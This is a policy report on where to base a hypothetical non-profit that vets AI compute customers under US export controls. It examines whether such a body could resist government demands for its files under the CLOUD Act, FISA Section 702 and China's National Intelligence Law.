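# Where to base a body that vets compute customers, and whether it could refuse government demands for its files

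## What a compute-vetting body would hold and how governments could reach it

Training or running a large AI model takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, and many AI developers rent them from a data centre instead of buying them. People in the field call this rented computing power "compute" and the firms that sell it "compute providers". Governments, especially the US government, increasingly want providers to know who their customers are, because a company that cannot lawfully buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent it in another country. Checking a customer means collecting identity papers, ownership charts and payment details, which someone then has to store.

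One candidate for that job is a vetting body, an intermediary that checks compute providers' customers and gives regulators conclusions instead of files. A regulator would learn, for example, that a customer's ultimate parent is in a restricted country, but would not receive the passports and share registers behind the finding. The arrangement does little for customers if a government can demand the files. Much therefore depends on the body's seat, the country where it is legally based, and on whether it could refuse that country's government, its host government. As of December 2026, no such body is known to be operating, and the published proposals give the work to the providers themselves.

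### From a banking rule to an export control

The idea comes from finance. US banks must verify who their clients are, find out who ultimately owns them and report suspicious activity, duties known as know-your-customer. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government place similar duties on compute providers. At the time, no American cloud company had to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips, and the export controls of October 2022, which restricted sales of such chips to China, did not cover rentals. Egan and Heim argued against a blanket ban on Chinese customers because a provider can cut off rented compute at any moment, which is impossible with an exported chip, and because a ban might only push Chinese firms towards suppliers the US cannot see. They wanted checks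 to begin at roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, so that only a handful of customers would face them.

A year later, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger role for the compute provider. The provider would secure its infrastructure, keep records, verify customers and some properties of their workloads, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules. It would act as an intermediary between developers and regulators, much as an airline does when it checks passengers' identities before boarding.

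Egan and Heim describe a problem that a separate vetting body could help with, though neither paper proposes one. Bank customers learned to break up payments to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, and an AI developer could likewise split one project across several providers. Providers could catch this by sharing information, but US antitrust law may restrict competitors from doing so. A body that serves several providers would see all of a customer's orders with them without revealing one provider's business to another. But it would also hold in one place files that are now spread across competing companies, making it a more attractive target for any government that wants them.

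The United States has written customer checks into its export controls. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 requires, as a condition of certain chip exports to China, that the final recipient run "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Renting computing power from third countries remained largely unrestricted. The law firm Wiley (2026) recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, had held since 2009 that supplying cloud computing was not subject to those controls.

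That position narrowed sharply on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It is an interim final rule, so it is binding while the agency still takes comments. According to the agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is meant to stop firms from using data centres in third countries to get round chip restrictions.

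The rule works through the supply of chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP, the measure of chip computing power in US export rules) to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country on list D:5, the US list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China and Hong Kong. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the 12,000,000 can come from one data centre or from several linked ones that share work and copy data as a single system. The firm adds that the rule also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after its chips arrive, and that operators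 that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

The "ultimate parent" test creates the paperwork, because a customer's own certificate of incorporation may show only a company in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence", which means finding out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through a chain of other companies. The Bureau was using this test before the rule, and in guidance from May 2026 it told exporters to seek licences on that basis (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

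### How many chips the threshold allows

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If a chip supports several lengths, its TPP is the highest of the results. The table shows the TPP of three Nvidia chips, based on the company's published peak speeds without the extra speed it advertises for sparse calculations.

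| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bits | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB300 (per graphics processor) | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

For the B200, the calculation is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000, and 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so three racks are enough.

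This threshold is far lower than the one Egan and Heim had in mind. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 759 H100s, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would need a little over two years to do that many. The 2023 proposal also counted operations over the life of a project, while the 2026 rule counts capacity, so a customer with 334 B200s exceeds the threshold on its first day. Vetting at this level covers mid-sized firms as well as the few companies at the frontier, so the body would hold more customer files.

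It is less clear how the rule adds up capacity. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as compute for "companies" in the listed countries, while Wiley describes it as compute for "an entity" there. Morrison Foerster says the industry should raise the mechanics of aggregation in its comments. If the threshold applies to all such customers at a site combined, whoever does the vetting has to keep a running total that includes even the small ones.

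### A non-profit with three data centres

The report uses one invented example from here on. A non-profit vets customers for three data centres, each owned by a different company, in Virginia, Dublin and Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Where the non-profit will be based is still undecided.

US law treats the sites differently. The Johor site faces the most paperwork because the November rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, unless the recipient company has a US headquarters or ultimate parent. The Dublin site faces only the remote-access test. The rule largely doesn't apply to the Virginia site, because it covers overseas data centres. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, note that Chinese companies may still lawfully build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad. The Virginia operator in the example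 vets its customers anyway, because it expects Congress or BIS to close that gap.

For each customer the non-profit keeps a customer file with the following contents:

- the certificate of incorporation, articles of association, registered address and tax number, with the names of directors and senior managers;
- an ownership chart up to the ultimate parent, with the full name, aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 per cent of it;
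- the means and source of payment;
- email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses;
- compute orders: which chips, at which site, for how long and for what stated purpose, and the names of anyone to whom the customer sublets.

Most of this comes from the requirements Egan and Heim suggest. The payment and contact details come from a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, which *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines. The rule would have made American providers report such details whenever a foreign customer trained a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The file contains no code, training data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because none of the checks requires them.

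That omission protects the customer's trade secrets, but it leaves the non-profit with the kind of record that US constitutional law protects least. Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect privacy from government searches, even on rented machines. The case is weaker for records of compute use. Under the third-party doctrine, a person who voluntarily gives information to someone else generally loses the Fourth Amendment's protection for it, and almost everything in a customer file is information given this way.

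Suppose a Singapore company asks for 400 B200s in Johor. Its ownership chart runs through a Cayman Islands holding company to a parent headquartered in Shenzhen. At 36,000 TPP per chip, the order comes to 14,400,000 TPP. The regulator would receive only three findings: the ultimate parent is in a listed country, the compute is above the threshold, and the recommender exemption does not apply. If the customer had instead ordered 200 chips in Dublin and 200 in Johor, each operator would have seen 7,200,000 TPP and no cause for concern. The rule would combine the two orders only if the sites were linked, but the non-profit would see both and could report the split.

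A regulator will not always accept a three-line conclusion. If the answer on the parent company is "no" and an intelligence agency believes otherwise, the regulator's obvious next step is to ask for the ownership chart. The non-profit also cannot delete a file once it has issued the conclusion. Egan and Heim want records of who received or was refused compute so that investigators can use them later, and US export regulations already require the parties to an export to keep their records for five years. Keeping these files for years makes the non-profit a custodian, meaning an organisation that holds data on behalf of others.

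### Four links through which a state can reach the files

Compelled access is a government's use of legal force to obtain data from whoever holds or controls it. A government could direct that force at four targets to get data from a custodian.

The state where the non-profit is incorporated has the strongest hold over it. That state can order the directors to hand over a file, fine them if they refuse, and eventually replace them or dissolve the organisation. It can also change the law. China's National Intelligence Law, for example, obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work.

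A controlling parent or a subsidiary in another country can give that country's government access to the files. US courts can order a person or company to produce data in its possession, custody or control, wherever the data is stored. The CLOUD Act of 2018 wrote the same principle into the law on communications and cloud providers. If the non-profit is based in Dublin but controlled by an American parent, a US court can order the parent to produce the files. A court is less certain to get them through a subsidiary in Virginia, because a subsidiary cannot normally give its parent orders. But if the subsidiary's staff routinely log in to the same database, a judge may well find that it has control in practice.

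The location of the files matters because police can seize a server no matter who owns it. If the non-profit keeps a copy of its files on a server in Johor, Malaysian authorities can take it. Encryption helps only if the key is kept somewhere else, and authorities can then pressure whoever holds it. The location also determines which privacy law applies and whether files may leave the country. The EU's highest court made that second question much harder for transfers to the United States in its 2020 Schrems II ruling.

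The link that organisations most easily overlook is having staff or assets in a country. A court can summon an analyst who lives in Dublin and has access to the database, and jail her for contempt if she stays silent. A government can freeze a bank account or refuse to renew a work permit. The non-profit needs people near its three sites to inspect papers and meet customers, so it already has links to the United States, Ireland and Malaysia before it chooses a seat. Choosing a fourth country would add a link without removing any of these.

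The data centres also hold customer records. Heim and colleagues note that compute providers already collect billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. A government that wants to know how many chips the Singapore company rents can ask the operator in Johor instead of the non-profit. Only the non-profit has the ownership chart, the identity papers behind it and combined information from all three sites.

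### Orders, secret orders and pressure

A government may demand the files through a public court order. The non-profit then knows what the government wants and on what legal ground, can contest the order before a judge, and can usually warn the customer. Other governments and customers can follow the case.

A secret order has the same legal force but forbids the recipient to mention it. For instance, the FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain customer records from telephone and internet companies, and can ban them from disclosing the demand. The recipient may be able to challenge such an order, usually out of public view, but the customer never learns of it.

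Informal pressure involves no order, so a court would have nothing to review, and the November rule gives American officials plenty of ways to apply it. The non-profit's clients in Dublin and Johor depend on American chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on the licences. An official would only have to remark that applications move faster when the vetting behind them is open to inspection. Under the rule, operators that keep serving existing customers from the listed countries without a licence "face future export restrictions", and BIS is considering import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion. None of this targets the non-profit, but its clients could still drop it within a month if they came to think that its confidentiality was making chips harder to get.

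### Three tests of credible resistance

The rest of the report puts three tests to each possible seat and each type of organisation.

The body must have a legal right to refuse government demands for its files. This could come from a statute, a blocking law (one that forbids handing data to foreign authorities except through approved channels) or a treaty that grants immunity. A promise in the non-profit's contracts with customers is not enough, because no court will let a private contract override a valid order.

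To withstand pressure, the body must also have money for years of litigation, more than one source of income, staff whom the demanding government cannot easily arrest or expel, and preferably another government willing to take its side. A non-profit that lives on fees from three data centres, all of which need licences from the same agency in Washington, would not meet this requirement, regardless of its charter.

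Finally, outsiders need a way to tell whether the body has given in to a government demand. The Singapore company cannot see anyone copy its file, and a custodian that has secretly complied looks the same from the outside as one that has refused. An access log held by an auditor in another country would be useful evidence, as would encryption that nobody can undo without a key from a second, independent organisation. The annual count of government demands that many technology companies publish is much weaker evidence, because a secret order may keep a demand out of the count and informal requests made by telephone are never counted.

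## A seat in the United States: the Microsoft Ireland case and the CLOUD Act

The United States is the obvious first candidate for the non-profit's seat because the regulator that wants its conclusions is in Washington and American companies design most of the chips. American courts have also spent decades deciding when a custodian must produce data it keeps abroad, so their rulings matter even to a body based in Dublin or Singapore. The best known of these disputes, the Microsoft Ireland case, concerned a single email account.

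### An inbox in Dublin

In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft email account that federal agents linked to drug trafficking. Microsoft kept the account details in the United States and the emails in Dublin. It had chosen Dublin based on the country the customer entered when signing up, which nobody checked. Microsoft handed over the account details and contested only the emails, according to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *Microsoft v. United States* (2016).

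The two sides disagreed about where the search would happen. The government compared the warrant to a subpoena, an order to produce documents, because no agent would enter a building in Ireland and Microsoft staff could retrieve the emails from the United States. Microsoft replied that copying a customer's private emails in Dublin is a search in Dublin, where American warrants have no force. The magistrate and then a district judge agreed with the government, and the court held Microsoft in contempt for refusing to comply.

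In July 2016 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed the rulings against Microsoft. Courts presume that an American statute applies only inside the country unless Congress says otherwise, and Congress had not done so in the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law behind the warrant. The court therefore concluded that the Act does not let courts enforce warrants for customers' emails that a provider keeps only on foreign servers.

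Even right after Microsoft's victory in the Second Circuit, an American non-profit that vets customers probably could not have kept its files from investigators by storing them in Dublin. The court accepted that a subpoena can reach a company's own business records abroad, and declined only to extend this to correspondence that a company holds for someone else. A customer file consists largely of business records, such as the analysts' findings, ownership charts and the log of compute orders. The non-profit could argue that it merely holds the passport scans for the customer, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that a bank's records about a depositor belong to the bank.

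The victory was also fragile. In January 2017 the court's judges split four to four on whether to rehear the case, which left the ruling in place, and the four who favored rehearing published dissents from the order in *Microsoft Corp. v. United States* (2017). Within weeks a magistrate judge in Philadelphia ordered Google to hand over emails stored on its foreign servers. The Supreme Court heard arguments in the Microsoft case in February 2018. A month later, before the justices had ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act as part of a spending bill. The government obtained a new warrant under the act, and the Court closed the case as moot, according to Justia's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018). Microsoft publicly supported the bill after fighting the case for more than four years, and the non-profit could not have paid for even the first two years of that litigation.

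### What the CLOUD Act requires

Congress settled the question of location in the *CLOUD Act* (2018), which requires a provider to preserve or disclose the communications and customer records in its possession, custody or control, whether they are inside or outside the United States. The Act creates no new kind of order. Investigators still need a warrant for most content, but a subpoena is enough for a customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, all of which are in the non-profit's customer files.

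Much now depends on "control", which the Act doesn't define, as *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) notes. Some American courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data, and others ask whether it could get the data in practice. A non-profit with its seat in Virginia would control the files in its Dublin and Johor offices under either test, because its directors can tell the staff there to send them. A foreign organisation has more room to refuse. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that companies outside the United States can put data beyond the exclusive reach of American law by changing how they manage their clouds.

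A provider caught between two countries' laws can ask a court to cancel an order, but the conditions are strict. It has 14 days to file. It must reasonably believe that the customer is not a US person and lives elsewhere, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". That means a government that has a data-access agreement with the United States in force and gives providers similar rights to object. The judge can cancel or change the order only if disclosure really would break that law, the customer really is foreign, and the interests of justice favour it. On this last point the judge weighs:

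- the interests of the United States, including the investigation, against those of the foreign government;
- the penalties that the provider or its employees could face abroad;
- the customer's location, nationality and ties to the United States;
- the provider's own ties to the United States;
- how important the data is to the investigation;
- whether investigators could get it in time by a less damaging route.

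While the judge decides, the provider must keep the data but does not normally have to hand it over.

This motion is almost useless to the non-profit. It covers only the contents of communications, and most of a customer file consists of records about the customer. Ireland and Malaysia would also have to qualify for agreements with the United States under the Act. By mid-2025 only the United Kingdom and Australia had agreements in force, and the European Union's talks with Washington, which began in 2019, had not produced one. Even an agreement might not help much, because the Act requires the foreign government to lift restrictions that would stop providers from answering American orders, and the motion depends on blocking laws of that kind.

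Outside this motion, a provider can still ask for comity, an older practice, unchanged by the Act, in which judges weigh another country's interests before enforcing an order. The Act also lets a provider tell a qualifying government about an order for the contents of an account belonging to one of that government's nationals or residents, even if a court has ordered the provider to keep silent. That would let an outside government learn of a demand, but again only a demand for content.

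The agreements also let foreign police send orders directly to American providers, without going through an American judge, once the Attorney General certifies that their country protects privacy and civil liberties well enough. No court can review the certification. The orders must concern serious crime, identify a specific person or account, and be subject to review by a court or other independent authority. They may not target US persons or anyone in the United States. According to a November 2024 Justice Department report to Congress, British authorities sent just over 20,000 orders to American providers in the agreement's first two years, nearly all of them for wiretaps, while American authorities sent 63 to British providers. If a vetting body counted as a provider, an American seat would expose it to orders from British and Australian police as well as the FBI.

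### Whether a vetting body is a "provider"

The CLOUD Act binds businesses that offer either an "electronic communication service", which lets users send or receive messages, or a "remote computing service", which sells computer storage or processing to the public. A body that checks passports does not obviously offer either. In 2005 a federal court in New York dismissed a claim that the airline JetBlue had broken the 1986 Act by giving passenger records to a military contractor. The judge held that taking bookings through a website did not make JetBlue a provider of either service.

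The 1986 Act obliges providers to answer orders and restricts what they may hand over voluntarily. JetBlue's passengers lost because neither part applied to an airline. The non-profit would probably be in the same position, so the CLOUD Act would not force it to produce its files, but the 1986 Act would not stop it from giving them to an official who asked without an order.

The answer could change if the non-profit runs a portal where customers upload documents and exchange messages with its analysts. Courts tend to look at each service separately, so a judge might decide that the Act covers the portal's messages but not the ownership charts.

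The data centres are a clearer case, since renting processing power to the public is a remote computing service. The Act also covers any American company that hosts the non-profit's files. Security Boulevard's *Surveillance Sans Frontiers, Thanks to the Internet* (2018) gives the example of a law firm that stores its records with a cloud company that is American or operates in the United States. Investigators can serve their warrant on the cloud company, which is a provider even though the law firm is not. The non-profit might never hear about such a warrant. It can reduce the risk by running its own servers, or by encrypting the files with keys that the host does not have.

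### Subpoenas for records abroad

Even without the CLOUD Act, prosecutors can obtain business records through a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring federal charges. It can subpoena records from any company over which an American court has jurisdiction. In the early 1980s a grand jury in Florida sought records from the Bank of Nova Scotia's branches in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands. Prosecutors served the subpoenas on the Canadian bank's Miami office, which did not have the records. The bank replied that Bahamian and Cayman secrecy laws forbade disclosure, but a federal appeals court enforced the subpoenas in 1982 and again in 1984. In the second case it also upheld fines of $25,000 a day that had reached $1.825 million. Lawyers still call such orders Bank of Nova Scotia subpoenas, and Justice Department rules require prosecutors to get approval from the department's international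 office before issuing one.

A company may have to give American authorities its files even if it has no American office. In 1983 the Second Circuit upheld a fine of $50,000 a day against Marc Rich & Co., a Swiss commodities trader that denied doing business in New York. The judges found that its alleged tax fraud with a subsidiary in New York was enough of a connection.

A blocking law does little to change this. In 1987, in a case about the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale, the Supreme Court held that a foreign blocking law does not take away an American court's power to order a company to produce evidence. The judge only has to take the foreign law into account. A non-profit incorporated in Dublin with analysts in Virginia would therefore be in roughly the same position as the Bank of Nova Scotia, but with much less money to pay the fines.

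BIS, the export-control agency, has its own subpoena power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it demand books and records from anyone subject to its rules, and those rules require even parties outside the United States to produce the records they must keep. It is unclear whether this covers the non-profit, because the duty to keep records falls on the parties to an export, and a vetting body may only be their contractor. The data centre in Johor has a weaker argument for refusing. If its contract entitles it to request the customer files from the non-profit, BIS can demand that it do so. The non-profit would therefore be wise to leave that clause out.

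The FBI probably could not send the non-profit a national security letter, which is a secret demand for customer records. Statutes limit these letters to certain businesses, chiefly communications companies, financial institutions and credit bureaus. But the FBI could send one to the non-profit's bank or email company and forbid the recipient to tell the non-profit.

Congress could give the non-profit a statutory right to refuse government demands for its files. The law already bars the Census Bureau from giving individual answers to the police or any other agency, and courts cannot order it to. But Congress can withdraw such protection. In 1942 it suspended census confidentiality for the war, and the next year the Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans living around Washington.

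### Section 702 after its lapse

Intelligence agencies have a broader power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them require American providers to hand over the communications of selected foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. A special court approves the programme's rules once a year, and the agencies then choose targets by email address or telephone number. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported 349,823 targets for 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If the finance director of the Singapore company were among them, the agencies could collect the email in which he sends the non-profit his passport scan.

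In 2024 Congress widened the definition of the companies that must help with surveillance under FISA Section 702. The old definition covered telephone companies, email and cloud services, and other communications providers with access to messages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the new one adds any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except for hotels and other public accommodation, dwellings, community facilities and places that serve food. Read literally, it covers a non-profit with a mail server. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for the type of business that had prompted it, which *The New York Times* reported to be a data centre, but that promise does not bind a later administration.

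Under this law, the non-profit would have less protection if it were based abroad. Agencies may not target US persons, a category that includes an organisation incorporated in Virginia but not an Irish one. They could still collect the Virginia body's correspondence with a foreign customer by targeting the customer.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Democrats had opposed an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, as CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported. Collection has continued because the surveillance court approved another year of it on 17 March, and the law keeps existing approvals, and the directives agencies have sent to companies under them, in force until the approvals expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the court can still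 hold a company in contempt for disobeying a directive.

Yahoo tested a similar gap in 2008, when an earlier surveillance law had lapsed. It refused to comply with a directive, but the court ruled that the directive was still valid, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, was less sure that the same would happen again and predicted "high-stakes litigation", according to News From The States. His doubt has some force for an organisation that does not exist yet, because the law expressly preserves directives that agencies had already issued, but it is less clear that they could send a first one to a new company.

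Congress had still not renewed Section 702 by early December. Supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress takes over. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expects "a very different 702" if renewal waits until next year (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). If nothing passes before the current approval ends in March 2027, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Renting chips for a parent in Shenzhen would not be enough on its own. Critics most want a warrant requirement, but that would not help the Singapore company because it would apply only to searches for Americans' communications.

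### Chip licences as leverage

If the non-profit chose Dublin, employed nobody in Virginia and hosted its own files, an American court would struggle to reach it. But its client in Johor would still need American chips, and BIS could make the client's licence conditional on whoever vets its customers opening their files to American inspectors. The non-profit would have no order to contest, and its client could not easily fight the condition, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts licensing decisions from the usual court review of government agencies.

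Banking law already contains a bargain of this kind. Under the Patriot Act of 2001, the Treasury and the Justice Department can subpoena records held abroad from a foreign bank that has an account with an American one. If the foreign bank ignores the subpoena, they can make the American bank close the account, which cuts off a route to dollars. Congress strengthened this power in 2021 and provided that a conflict with foreign secrecy law is not enough by itself to cancel such a subpoena. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks, one of which had no branch in the United States, in an investigation of North Korean payments.

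The government has so far asked for less with chips. In October 2024 BIS opened a scheme that let approved foreign data centres receive advanced chips without a licence for each shipment. Applicants had to supply information about their customers and accept on-site reviews by American officials. The January 2026 rule on exports to China likewise leaves customer checks to the recipient.

An episode from 2021 more closely resembles a demand for files. During a worldwide chip shortage, the Commerce Department asked manufacturers, including Taiwan's TSMC, to name their main customers for each product. The request was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she might have to compel companies that ignored it. TSMC responded but said it had left out data on individual customers, and the department did not pursue the matter. However, TSMC makes chips that American companies cannot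 get elsewhere, whereas a vetting body would be easy to replace.

Washington is not publicly known to have made a chip licence conditional on access to a third party's confidential vetting files. Foreign governments still worry about this sort of dependence on Washington. *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the State Department told its diplomats to counter the idea that Washington can remotely switch off American technology abroad.

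### The American defence and the critics' reply

Four months later, on 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent diplomats a cable telling them to defend the CLOUD Act to foreign officials by 19 December. Reuters obtained the cable, and The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026) lists Rubio's three arguments: American law has safeguards, including Justice Department oversight and judicial review; many other countries have similar rules on data abroad; and the Act is unlike China's data laws, which Rubio says compel companies to hand over data without due process or a right of appeal. Rubio also complains that France's cloud certification scheme and a proposed EU cloud law shut out American firms. He notes that the dispute has spread to Malaysia, where the non-profit has its most heavily regulated client.

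The claim about other countries is largely right. Since August 2026, for instance, an EU regulation has let prosecutors in member states order service providers to hand over data wherever they store it. Critics reply that American companies run most of the world's commercial cloud, so an American order can reach far more foreigners than a Belgian or Malaysian one.

Judicial review is also a safeguard, and a custodian can beat the government in open court, as Microsoft did in 2016. But it protects customer files less well than it protected the emails in that case. The CLOUD Act's motion to quash or modify a demand does not cover such files, and only the provider can bring it. Licence conditions are also largely outside judicial review.

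According to EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026), American rules focus on who controls the data, while European rules focus on whether the provider is insulated from foreign legal demands. Better safeguards would not satisfy a government that takes the European view, because it does not want an American judge to rule on such demands at all, however fairly. President Trump's threats of tariffs, sanctions and territorial seizures against allies have hardened that view, according to The News International.

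Neither side has good figures on how often the US government uses this power to obtain data stored abroad. The Justice Department does not appear to publish a count of its demands for data on foreign servers. Amazon's cloud division says that, since it began keeping track in 2020, it has not given the US government any content that it stored outside the country for business or government customers. This suggests that disclosures of content are rare, at least at one large company. Amazon's statement does not cover demands for names, payment details and compute orders.

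## A seat in China: the National Intelligence Law and the TikTok rulings

Rubio's defence of the CLOUD Act rests partly on a contrast with China. Chinese law would affect the non-profit wherever it was based, though hardly anyone would propose Beijing as the seat of a body that reports to Washington. This is because the customers it most needs to check have parent companies in China, and it may want staff there who can read a Shenzhen company's share register. Chinese customers also have a decent argument for a body in China, since American prosecutors could subpoena the files of an American one.

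### Duties, powers and limits in the 2017 law

The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. This duty is in Article 7, the one foreign critics quote. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies of the state security service, the police and the military require organisations and citizens to give "necessary" help.

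Article 16 matters more to a custodian because it lets intelligence officers with the right papers enter restricted premises, question people, and inspect or take files. An officer who wanted the Singapore company's file could take it without relying on the non-profit's duty to help.

Under Article 28 the authorities can detain anyone who obstructs intelligence work for up to 15 days, and can bring criminal charges in serious cases. Article 29 sets similar penalties for leaking intelligence secrets, so an analyst who warned the customer would risk detention or prosecution.

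The law also limits intelligence work, which must respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations (Article 8). Officers may not exceed their powers or leak trade secrets or personal information (Article 19), and anyone may report an abuse to the "relevant authorities", which must investigate and reply (Article 27). But no article requires a judge to approve a request or lets the recipient contest one in court, and a complaint goes to another part of the same state. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by the Government of Canada, reports that only the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, directs military intelligence. Complaints about that work therefore look especially unpromising.

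Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 also requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security organs collect data to protect national security or investigate crime. The officers need approval under "strict" procedures, but the law doesn't say that it must come from a court. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. But Article 36 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the government's approval. In serious cases, a company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business licence.

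A vetting body in Beijing would therefore have to give Chinese security officers access to its files and withhold them from American officers. It might need Chinese approval to send even its conclusions to BIS. The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, which would include a three-line finding about a customer's parent company. BIS employs criminal investigators, so a Chinese official could plausibly call it a law enforcement body. In that case the non-profit could not do its basic job without permission from the government whose companies it was reporting on.

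### How far Article 7 goes

Many American politicians read Article 7 as an unlimited duty to hand over data. Representative Dan Crenshaw, for example, told a congressional hearing that TikTok's Chinese parent ByteDance and TikTok employees in China must help Chinese intelligence "whenever they are called upon" and keep it secret (quoted in Pekingnology's *TikTok ban is no way to address concerns on China's data security*). Tanner (2017) made a more careful case in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*. He called the new obligations "ill-defined and open-ended" and saw signs that the drafters wanted to make citizens help Chinese spies as well as guard against foreign ones.

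Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar who runs the translation site China Law Translate, disputed this in a 2024 essay, *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*. Daum doubts that the drafters of Article 7 meant to make people gather or share information. Article 7 has no penalty of its own, and the penalties elsewhere in the law apply to obstruction, which is more than declining to help. The law never defines intelligence. The best clue to its meaning is Article 11, which tells the agencies to collect information about acts harming China's security or interests that foreign organisations carry out, direct or fund. The phrase "in accordance with the law" in Article 7 might also mean that other statutes apply, such as the personal information law.

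Daum argues that a company in China would struggle to resist a direct request from the security services however the law is worded, because no independent institution would back its refusal. Cory (2026) similarly testified to a US congressional commission on China that no independent judiciary can review the state's access to data and that no rule would reveal when access occurs.

The two readings have nearly the same result for a compute-vetting body. An intelligence officer could easily describe the body's reports to Washington as a foreign-directed act that harms China's interests, so its files would fall within even the narrow reading based on Article 11. The personal information statute would be little help, since it lets state bodies process personal data to carry out their legal duties, without telling the person if notice would interfere with those duties.

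The broad reading overstates how obedient Chinese companies are. The ride-hailing company Didi at first refused to give police its data during a murder investigation, and Tencent and Alibaba declined to supply customer data to a credit-scoring scheme under the central bank. None of these was an intelligence request, however, and Alibaba's refusal did not last. Its financial affiliate, Ant, began sharing consumer credit data with the central bank in 2021, the year after regulators stopped Ant's stock market listing. *TikTok* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, describes Beijing's ability to compel companies based in China as both "legal and extra-legal", and Ant's experience fits that description better than either reading of Article 7.

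### Subsidiaries and staff outside China

Article 7 has no territorial limit, and Article 10 lets the agencies work abroad. Lawyers disagree about how far the law applies outside China. In 2018 the telecoms company Huawei submitted an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun that the law does not bind Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. The Swedish firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that the law applies to all Chinese citizens and could apply to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Neither opinion settles much, because Huawei submitted Zhong Lun's in its own defence, and the Swedish lawyers worked from an English translation and did not attempt to interpret the law as a Chinese court would.

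How far a country's law reaches matters less than ordinary corporate control, because directors in Beijing could demand files held in Johor just as directors in Virginia could. Moving the body's seat to Dublin removes that way of getting the files.

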